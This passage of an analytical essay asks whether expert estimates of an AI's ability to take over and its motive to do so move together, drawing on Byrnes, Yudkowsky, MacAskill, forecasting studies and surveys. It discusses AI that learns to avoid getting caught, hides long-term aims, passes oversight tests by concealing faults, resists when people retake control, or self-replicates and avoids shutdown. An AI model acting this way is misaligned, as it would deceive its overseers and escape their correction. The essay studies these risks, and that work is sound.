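The new kind of AI also wouldn't imitate people, and Byrnes thinks imitation is the main source of current models' decency. But most people aren't ruthless, and their decency doesn't come from predicting text. So he also needs the premise that nobody knows how to give such an AI good motives by other means.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes locates the problem in the reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens to the AI. Developers who train a language model on human feedback use reward to nudge it towards some of the behaviours it already has. A brain-like AI would have to learn all of its behaviour from scratch through reward, and punishing bad behaviour might only teach it not to get caught. Byrnes thinks a good reward function exists, because evolution gave people compassion using the equivalent of perhaps dozens to hundreds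 of lines of code. He is trying to work out what those lines would be.

He also doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months building a company, and the weaker one checks one decision in a thousand. To judge even that one decision, the checker would have to learn most of what the stronger AI had learned about the business. Learning it might change the checker's motives.

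If researchers solved the reward problem, the new kind of AI would be just as able to take over but would not want to. A sudden takeoff makes a solution less likely, because researchers would have to find it while the new method still looked unimportant.

The motive argument also depends less on the new kind of AI than the ability argument does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models would become ruthless too if developers changed them enough to reach superintelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people each give a 50% chance to superintelligence coming from a new kind of AI. In that case, both put ability at 90% and motive at 85%. If superintelligence comes from language models instead, both put ability at 50%, and they disagree only about how likely those models are to have a takeover motive.

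| Chance of motive if superintelligence comes from language models | Chance of both ability and motive | Average ability times average motive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43.25% | 36.75% |
| 75%, closer to Byrnes's view | 57% | 56% |

For someone who expects language models to stay fairly decent, the kind of AI is an important influence on estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive. It mostly affects the ability estimate for someone who accepts Byrnes's whole argument, so it creates very little correlation between the two estimates.

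### Whether a new kind of AI would arrive suddenly

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one researcher argued that takeoff would probably be slower even if superintelligence required something very different from language models. Developers would first build weak versions of the new method and could combine them with language models, so progress would speed up without a complete break. They would also probably get the method working on huge clusters of chips before they made it efficient. The researcher expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Even a simple method can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took a great deal of work.

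Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Byrnes estimates that this step took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If human-level AI runs on one gaming card, 300 times as much computing power is a few hundred cards, which a small company could buy. If the first human-level AI already fills the world's largest data centre, the same step could take years. The disagreement about how suddenly AI would pass human level is therefore largely about how much computing power the first human-level AI would need.

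Another commenter argued that evolution builds brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. So if the brain's method consists of, say, 20 separate inventions, researchers might build a mediocre general AI after finding a few of them and then spend years finding the rest. Someone replied with the example of steam engines. Engineers improved them step by step, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

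Byrnes answered that weak versions may well exist, but they won't do anything language models can't. His claim covers only the period between overtaking language models and reaching superintelligence. His argument becomes stronger as language models improve, because the new AI then has to be better before anyone pays attention to it. But the new AI would also enter a world with stronger defences and more automated research, so it would be less likely to be able to overpower everyone.

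In February 2026 Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he put the probability of doom at 90%. He still expected the new kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years, perhaps less than one. He no longer said that language models would "plateau", because they could keep improving at some things, as chess programs do at chess, without ever matching the brain at others.

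Byrnes also gave a more direct reason why the same change would affect both ability and motive, and concluded from it that "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both." A language model can keep a new idea in the text it is working on, but he thinks inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require it to keep rewriting its weights. If only the weight changes that get results are kept, he expects the AI to become both more capable and more ruthless. If changes are kept regardless of results, he expects it to get worse at thinking.

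This argument assumes that only results would decide which changes survive. Developers could also reject changes that made an AI less honest, if they could detect them. Whether they could still detect such changes as the AI's ideas moved beyond human knowledge is much the same question as whether anyone can solve the reward problem.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple answer even though a million-dollar prize had failed to produce one. The proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 was enormous. One proof is weak evidence about whether a simple learning method exists, but it counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a code editor or a search engine.

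### Four other worldviews

Yudkowsky and Soares are about as pessimistic as Byrnes, but their argument doesn't require a new kind of AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that small differences between what developers want and what an AI pursues in training can become very large once the AI is smarter. He and Yudkowsky think a jump in capability is likely, but their argument for expecting disaster doesn't depend on one.

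Byrnes is slightly more hopeful than Yudkowsky that research could succeed. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution has two steps between the designer and the behaviour, because evolution shaped people's drives and those drives shaped what people wanted. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, which removes one step. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, much as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend.

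The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on how it is defined. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. Others expect more than ten years' worth, or a godlike superintelligence. MacAskill gives a 10% to 20% chance to much more progress than his best guess, and says this difference in expectations may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some colleagues.

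Even his best guess, three years' progress, would be a large advance. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the long-run trend METR reported in early 2025, three years' progress would make those tasks about 35 times as long. The larger, less likely explosions may still account for most of his risk estimate. If the chance of one is 15%, and the risk of takeover is 20% with one and 2.4% without, the total risk is about 5%, and three-fifths of it comes from the larger explosions.

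MacAskill favours many partial measures, including ways to slow the explosion. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would help, though he often changes his mind. An explosion that began sooner would have fewer chips, so it would be slower and give people more warning. A critic in the same discussion doubted that such measures would bring the risk below 50%. Someone who expects several years of warning will value partial measures far more than someone who expects a single critical try.

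Pope and Belrose are optimistic mainly about motive. They think developers can shape an AI's values through its training data, and they don't expect AI to make a leap in capability like the one humans made. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. That figure dates from 2023, before developers relied as heavily on reinforcement learning as they do now.

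Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic mainly because they doubt that AI will be able to take over. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a new method is invented, companies still have to build useful products with it and people have to change how they work, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that being very good at reasoning doesn't by itself give an AI control over anything, and that people can limit what it controls through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions.

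*Foom & Doom 1* uses industrial design to show how Byrnes's view differs from two others. People who see AI as a normal technology expect humans to do a lot of work to adapt it to each new kind of design job. Many researchers who focus on language models expect AI to do that work instead. Byrnes expects the work to be unnecessary, because an AI like a human brain could just learn the job, much as a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours.

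The table compares the five worldviews. None of these people gives separate figures for ability and motive, so the last two columns are inferences from their arguments.

| Worldview | Do skills carry further than values? | Will capability jump? | Will pretraining supply human-like values? | Takeover ability | Takeover motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes, and values keep changing as the AI learns | Yes, with a new kind of AI | Not in a superintelligence | Very high | Very high, unless someone solves the reward problem |
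| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, much further | Likely, but their case doesn't need it | No | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| MacAskill | Not so far that alignment work is futile | Probably not, but progress will be very fast | Not central to his case | Moderate, or high after a large explosion | Fairly low |
| Pope and Belrose | No | No | Largely yes | Moderate, and rising gradually | Low |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Even skills carry over slowly outside the laboratory | No | Not central to their case | Low | Uncertain, but people can contain it |

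People disagree about ability partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI they expect over the next few decades, which they doubt will resemble a superintelligence. Two people could agree about what a superintelligence could do and still disagree about whether anyone will build one.

The optimists would also respond differently to the same news. If an AI ran a large company for a year without help, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong reason to raise their estimate of takeover ability, but Pope and Belrose could stay almost as optimistic because they expect capable AI to have good values. If researchers found that a widely used model had been hiding a long-term aim, Pope and Belrose would have more to reconsider than Narayanan and Kapoor would.

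### Beliefs that raise one estimate and lower the other

In Byrnes's worldview, the same belief raises both estimates, but other beliefs raise one and lower the other. For example, an AI that generalizes well because it grasps the purpose of what people teach it could run an unfamiliar factory competently and also be honest with the workers there. An AI that had learned only shallow rules might fail at both. Someone unsure which kind developers will build should expect high ability to come with low motive, which makes the combined risk smaller than the product of average ability and average motive.

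Some people have changed their minds in this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, surprised Liron by how much it could do and how readily it followed instructions and then stopped. He became more impressed by AI's abilities and slightly less worried about its motives, though he still expects disaster eventually. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes an estimate of doom that fell over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Capability rose greatly over the same period.

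These updates are about current AI, and whether an AI stops after a programming task is a weak test of what it would do if it could take over. Byrnes considers Claude's good behaviour no evidence either way about a future AI that gets its abilities from a different source. That behaviour is better evidence for someone who expects future AI to be a more capable version of Claude.

A jump in capability could also lower an AI's motive to take over by reducing competition between companies. If one company is far ahead, it has less reason to rush and can use some of its lead for testing. For this reason, a commenter in *The only thing which actually matters here is foom vs no foom* was happier about one project gaining a decisive advantage. The project's AI would be more able to take over, because it would have no equal, but it might also have better goals. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts that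 a leading group could slow down if it kept its methods secret, but he expects the group to gain months at best.

Smooth progress can increase AI's ability to take over by giving it more access. Suppose AI improves steadily for ten years and people gradually let it manage payrolls, power grids and military supplies. It would then already be running systems that an equally intelligent AI would have to break into if it appeared suddenly. But its developers would also have had ten years to study and correct its goals. Compared with a sudden jump, smooth progress might therefore leave AI with less motive to take over but more ability, provided that its growing access helps it more than better defences hold it back.

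*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one route to disaster in which people gradually cede control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles. This loss of control may not begin with an AI that wants power, but it becomes a takeover if people try to take back control and the AI systems resist. Restricting AI systems' permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would help only if companies kept the restrictions in place after years without an accident.

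People are also more likely to give control to an AI that seems to have good motives. Suppose 20 out of 100 AI systems would take over if they could, and people give wide control only to the systems that pass a test.

| What the test does | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most bad systems | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 6% |
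| Catches none | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| Penalizes honesty about mistakes | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 25% |

If AI systems get more access by passing a test of good behavior, the test links ability and motive across systems within a single world. The systems with the most access are less likely than the rest to have bad motives if the test is good, but more likely to have them if it rewards systems that hide their faults. A person who doesn't know how good the test is can't assume that giving control to well-behaved AI will keep the ability to take over away from systems with a motive to do so.

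### Which answers depend on each other

The strongest connection among the three cruxes is between the kind of AI and the values it gets from pretraining. If superintelligence never trains on human text, pretraining can't give it human values, but developers might still give it good values in another way.

The connection between generalization and jumps is weaker. If one method of learning works in every field, finding it could improve every skill at once, which makes a jump more plausible. But developers could find the method piece by piece, or need years to make it affordable. The researcher who replied to Byrnes accepted that a new kind of AI was possible without accepting that it would arrive suddenly.

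A jump doesn't imply bad values either. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever first builds superintelligence to keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but expect people to lose control of it. The two groups give similar answers about ability and opposite answers about motive.

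Some people's views of AI risk depend almost entirely on whether capability jumps. The commenter who welcomed a decisive advantage also conceded that most of their optimistic arguments fail if capability explodes, so a jump would give them reason to reconsider motive as well as ability. Learning that progress will be slow should change Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of motive much less.

People may also hold certain beliefs in combination because of what their colleagues discuss. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as the path to superintelligence. He says many of them will agree, if asked directly, that a major change is possible, but answer every other question as if it won't happen. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* admitted that they had stopped thinking about other kinds of AI because everyone was talking about language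 models. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which sceptics rarely learn. Outsiders then attack the conclusion without examining the separate arguments behind it.

Treating beliefs as connected merely because the same people hold them can distort a risk estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a jump in AI capabilities and a 40% chance that an AI's values will fail in new situations. The chance that the AI is able to take over is 80% with a jump and 30% without one. The chance that it has a motive to do so is 60% if its values fail and 10% if they hold. If the jump and the failure of values are independent, the chance of both ability and motive is 13.5%. If a jump always comes with failed values, that chance rises to 18%, even though the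 overall chances of ability and of motive stay the same. Someone who uses the higher figure needs a reason why a jump would make values fail, such as that it leaves too little time to correct them.

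## Whether experts' views on ability and motive move together

The worldviews compared so far belong to people who have argued about AI risk for years and have had time to make their beliefs fit together. Researchers could test whether views on takeover ability and takeover motive go together more widely by asking many experts to estimate each separately. None of the three most relevant studies did this, but all three contain evidence about beliefs that bear on ability, motive or both.

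### Correlation between people and within one person's estimates

In the earlier example, AI had an 80% chance of takeover ability and a 60% chance of motive in World 1, and chances of 20% and 10% in World 2. Suppose Ana is certain that we live in World 1 and Ben is certain that we live in World 2. A survey of people like them would find that those who give higher chances of ability also give higher chances of motive. But ability and motive aren't correlated within either person's beliefs. Given her beliefs, Ana can correctly multiply 80% by 60% to get a 48% chance that AI has both, because she isn't unsure about anything that affects both.

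Suppose everyone in the survey thinks the two worlds are equally likely. They all answer 50% for ability and 35% for motive, so the survey finds no correlation between the two answers across people. But each of them should put the chance of both at 25%, not the 17.5% they would get by multiplying their two answers.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI. A survey that records only each expert's best guess therefore leaves out much of this variation.

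Correlation between people still matters to someone who relies on experts. A reader who thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right is in the same position as a person unsure which of the two worlds they are in, and should average Ana's and Ben's overall risk estimates. Averaging their answers on ability and motive separately and then multiplying the two averages would repeat the mistake in Bates's simulation.

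Neither kind of correlation shows whether ability and motive are actually linked. Experts may agree that they are because they all relied on the same mistaken source. Past accuracy doesn't yet help much in choosing whom to believe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's 2022 tournament included 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had no significant correlation with views about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% chance to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

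### Two groups that debated for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended mainly by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

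The groups agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then, meaning human extinction or an almost total and lasting collapse. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments they heard in the project.

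The institute traced the gap to four disagreements: how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The disagreement about goals concerns motive, and the rest mostly concern ability. So the concerned group was more pessimistic about both, as we would expect if they disagreed about a shared crux.

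But the institute's selection of participants could have produced this pattern by itself. It recruited sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Suppose that everyone gives either 60% or 1% for ability and either 60% or 1% for motive, and that all four combinations are equally common, so the two answers are uncorrelated. Multiplying them gives a risk above 10% for people who answer 60% to both, and below 1% for everyone else. The first group averages 60% on each question and the second about 21%, so the groups differ on both questions even though no belief connects the two answers.

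The study also asked about extinction rather than takeover, and extinction is harder to bring about. A sceptic might think that AI could easily seize every government but would struggle to reach people on remote islands. That person would seem to doubt AI's ability in this study, but not in a study of takeover.

The participants searched for short-term cruxes, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points, or 5%, of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen, because the concerned participant's forecast would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% while the sceptic's would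 barely move from 0.2%. The gap would narrow if METR didn't find them, because the concerned participant's forecast would fall to 19.4%.

The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and about AI harmfully seeking power. Someone who takes AI's ability to take over for granted has little uncertainty about it, so their estimates of ability and motive can hardly be correlated, even if both differ from a sceptic's.

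Participants also disagreed about what signs of ability would imply about motive. Ten thought catastrophe would be more likely in a world where the global economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI useful enough to produce it would also be dangerous. Each of the two groups included people on both sides of this disagreement.

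The Forecasting Research Institute did not measure how the short-term cruxes were correlated with each other, but it suspected that some were and listed the question for future work. For example, a world where METR finds power-seeking AI is more likely to be one where AI can write and release new AI by itself. The anonymized data and code are public in the institute's *adversarial collab* repository, so other researchers could look for patterns. But the data cover only 22 people, and a sample that small has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two answers only if the correlation is about 0.57 or stronger. With 85 people, 0.3 would be enough.

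### Tools that people can switch off

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed more people and didn't choose them by how worried they were. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

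Experts who believed that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own also tended to believe that people can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that views on ability and motive go together. An AI without goals would have no motive to take over, and an AI that people could always switch off would be unable to. But the correlations may be modest, since Field counted any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

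The correlation also doesn't require a single belief that drives both estimates. Someone who expects AI to have no goals can conclude directly that it won't resist being switched off. This link is within the AI system itself, because its lack of goals keeps people in control of it. An uncertain person who reasoned this way would still have correlated estimates, but the correlation wouldn't come from a belief about jumps, generalization or pretraining.

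Comparing professions gives a different picture from comparing individuals. The table shows average agreement on the five-point scale.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

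Safety researchers were far more doubtful than academics that people could switch AI off, but only slightly more likely to expect AI to have self-preservation drives. Relative to the usual spread of answers to each statement, the gap on the off switch was about three and a half times as large. So the professions seem to disagree more about whether people can stay in control than about whether AI will want to preserve itself. The gap on motive was larger for the statement about tools, at least between safety researchers and people in industry, so the result depends partly on the wording.

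The safety researchers' figures are also very uncertain. These researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. The wording "always just turn off" may also have kept people who think the switch would usually work from agreeing.

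Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that they could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts at random, including an article that didn't mention existential risk, and found no clear change in their beliefs. A short text is a weak test of the effect that years of reading might have, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of scepticism.

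### Arguments from a podcast

Surveys rarely record why people hold their beliefs. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons guests gave on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. They used three language models to extract the guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and then to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. This comparison found 7,526 pairs of arguments with conflicting conclusions. They also used the models to look for the root disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

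About 40% of the root disagreements were over causes, such as whether improving an AI also makes it safer, and 26% were over forecasts. Both shares were well above what would be expected from the mix of premises. Only 11% were over values and 19% over current facts. The speakers mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible and disagreed about how AI works and where it is heading. Shared cruxes are beliefs about how AI works or where it is heading, but so are beliefs that affect estimates of only ability or only motive.

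A comparison of two guests shows how one disagreement can lead to others. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks people can manage the risks by improving AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
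- whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The other four disagreements all followed from the one about gradual arrival. They were about whether developers can add safeguards step by step, whether they can build in obedience, whether better AI is automatically safer, and whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine.

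The models' analysis only partly supports what looks like a shared crux here. In that analysis, obedience, which concerns motive, depends on gradual arrival. But the clearest disagreement about ability, whether good AI could defeat rogue AI, is a separate root. A person could reasonably trace that disagreement to gradual arrival too, because a sharp jump could leave the rogue AI without any equals to fight it. The analysis also contrasts LeCun's forecast of gradual progress with Yampolskiy's forecast that AI will keep improving and eventually modify itself, but Yampolskiy could accept gradual progress and still make that forecast.

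On ability, LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. On motive, he thinks people have little reason to give AI a drive to dominate and good reasons to make it submissive. The investor Marc Andreessen connects ability and motive in the opposite way from most pessimists. He finds it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could lead it astray. On this view, greater ability is a reason to expect better motives.

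It is less clear how many other guests discuss both ability and motive. Twelve speakers combined the two in the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. The optimists' arguments are more often about one or the other. Ten speakers questioned AI's ability, seeing no believable path to superintelligence in the near future. The argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people and did not evolve, which concerns motive, appeared six times. Koçak and colleagues counted speakers separately for each argument, so it is unclear whether the same optimists made both.

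Pessimists also have more reason to discuss both ability and motive. To argue that a takeover is likely, they have to show that AI could take over and would try, while an optimist can deny either one and never mention the other. So pessimists' beliefs can look more connected than optimists' in recorded debates, even if a questionnaire would find no difference. This fits the finding that pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises behind them, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones.

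Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately, but not that they correctly identified which disagreements depend on which others. Also, one host chose all the guests, and some spoke years before current AI existed.

### Other reasons for the pattern

Shared cruxes could explain why views on ability and motive go together, but people could also pick up both views from those around them. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants may have had good reason to give this weight, since a trusted peer who becomes less worried has probably been swayed by some evidence. But a newcomer who adopts a respected colleague's views on both ability and motive adds to the correlation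 between these views across people without having any reason to connect the two.

General optimism or fear could have the same effect. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every extinction risk, not only AI, though the gap was largest for AI. So temperament may explain part of the difference, but it can't easily explain all of it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 2023 participants about a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100. In Field's survey, industry workers were the most likely to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, but also the most likely to reject the idea that safety work wastes time, a combination that a simple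 liking for AI would not predict.

The concerned group also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics, who doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Since nobody has seen a superintelligence, the case for its ability and the case for its motive both rely on theory, and someone who distrusts theory will discount both. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this is a real difference in how people think. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another wondered whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on subjects other than AI.

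The sceptics also reason through chains of steps. They tended to say that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to say that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both groups therefore risk the error described earlier, of multiplying the probabilities of steps that share a cause as if they were independent.

Field warned that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond to the survey. If those people also have the most consistent views on ability and motive, the survey would exaggerate the correlation. For example, a researcher who worries about AI's motives but doubts its ability may find the subject less urgent and not respond.

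The evidence is strongest for trust in theory and for the influence of peers, because the 2023 participants showed that they understood each other's arguments and still hardly changed their minds. But their lack of movement is only weak evidence against shared cruxes. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030, such as what goals a far more capable AI would have, and people can disagree about such things for decades without either side ignoring evidence.

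### What newer panel data add

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Panel members gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

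This is closer to a test of correlation within one person's estimates, because the same people answered for both scenarios. Their totals depended heavily on the pace of progress. But the institute did not report separate estimates of ability and motive, and the catastrophe could also come from people misusing AI. Even if the panel members had been thinking only of takeover, very different beliefs could have produced the same totals, as these invented figures show.

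| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Only ability changes | 4% ability × 50% motive = 2% | 20% ability × 50% motive = 10% |
| Both change | 10% ability × 20% motive = 2% | 25% ability × 40% motive = 10% |

For someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, the overall risk is 6% in both rows. Multiplying average ability by average motive also gives 6% in the top row, but only 5.25% in the bottom row, because the pace of progress is a shared crux only in that row. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written comments that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. That could mean less time to strengthen defences, to correct AI's goals, or both.

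Another round of the panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered only capability. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did. If they now expect faster progress but are still less worried about a catastrophe this century, their doubts would have to be about something other than the pace of software progress, such as AI's motives or the difficulty of acting in the physical world.

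### A survey that could separate the explanations

A better survey would choose experts at random, regardless of how worried they are, and pay them enough that most would reply. It would describe one AI system in detail, for example a million copies of a system that does every remote job better than the best human experts. The researchers would then ask how likely this AI is to succeed if it tried to take over, and how likely it is to try if it expected to succeed. Without that last condition, experts who thought the AI was more able to take over might also rate it more likely to try, because a better chance of success would give it more reason to. Asking the two questions a week apart, in random order, would make people less likely to adjust one answer to match the other.

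The researchers would also ask each person how likely they think a sharp jump is, and what their answers on ability and motive would be with and without one. They would ask the same questions about the beliefs on generalization and pretraining. From the answers, they could calculate how strongly ability and motive are correlated within each person's own estimates, and compare this with the correlation between people. The researchers could check each person's consistency by asking directly for the chance that the AI has both the ability and the motive.

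Further questions would help to separate the rival explanations, although several of them could be true at once.

| Explanation | What the survey would find if it is important |
|---|---|
| Shared cruxes | People change both answers when they suppose that a crux is true, and people who agree about the cruxes show little remaining correlation |
| Influence of peers | The correlation is strong across the whole sample but weak among people who work together and read the same writers |
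| General optimism or fear | People who give high answers on both also give high figures for unrelated dangers, such as pandemics |
| Trust in long arguments | People who give high answers on both also find long arguments convincing on subjects unrelated to AI |
| Who takes part | The correlation shrinks as reluctant people join after reminders or higher payments |

An experiment would give stronger evidence about whether the same beliefs drive both estimates. Researchers could show half of the experts a new result about capability, such as a sudden leap in hacking by a model whose goals nobody has studied, and then ask all of them about ability and motive. If the experts who saw the result raised their estimates of motive as well as ability, they would be treating it as evidence about both. The result would have to be real and surprising, since Field's short texts did little to change views.

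The researchers should also question the same people again after major events, because people may not know in advance how events will change their forecasts. In the 2023 collaboration, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. A few of them then lowered their forecasts substantially that spring, when governments began to take AI risk seriously.
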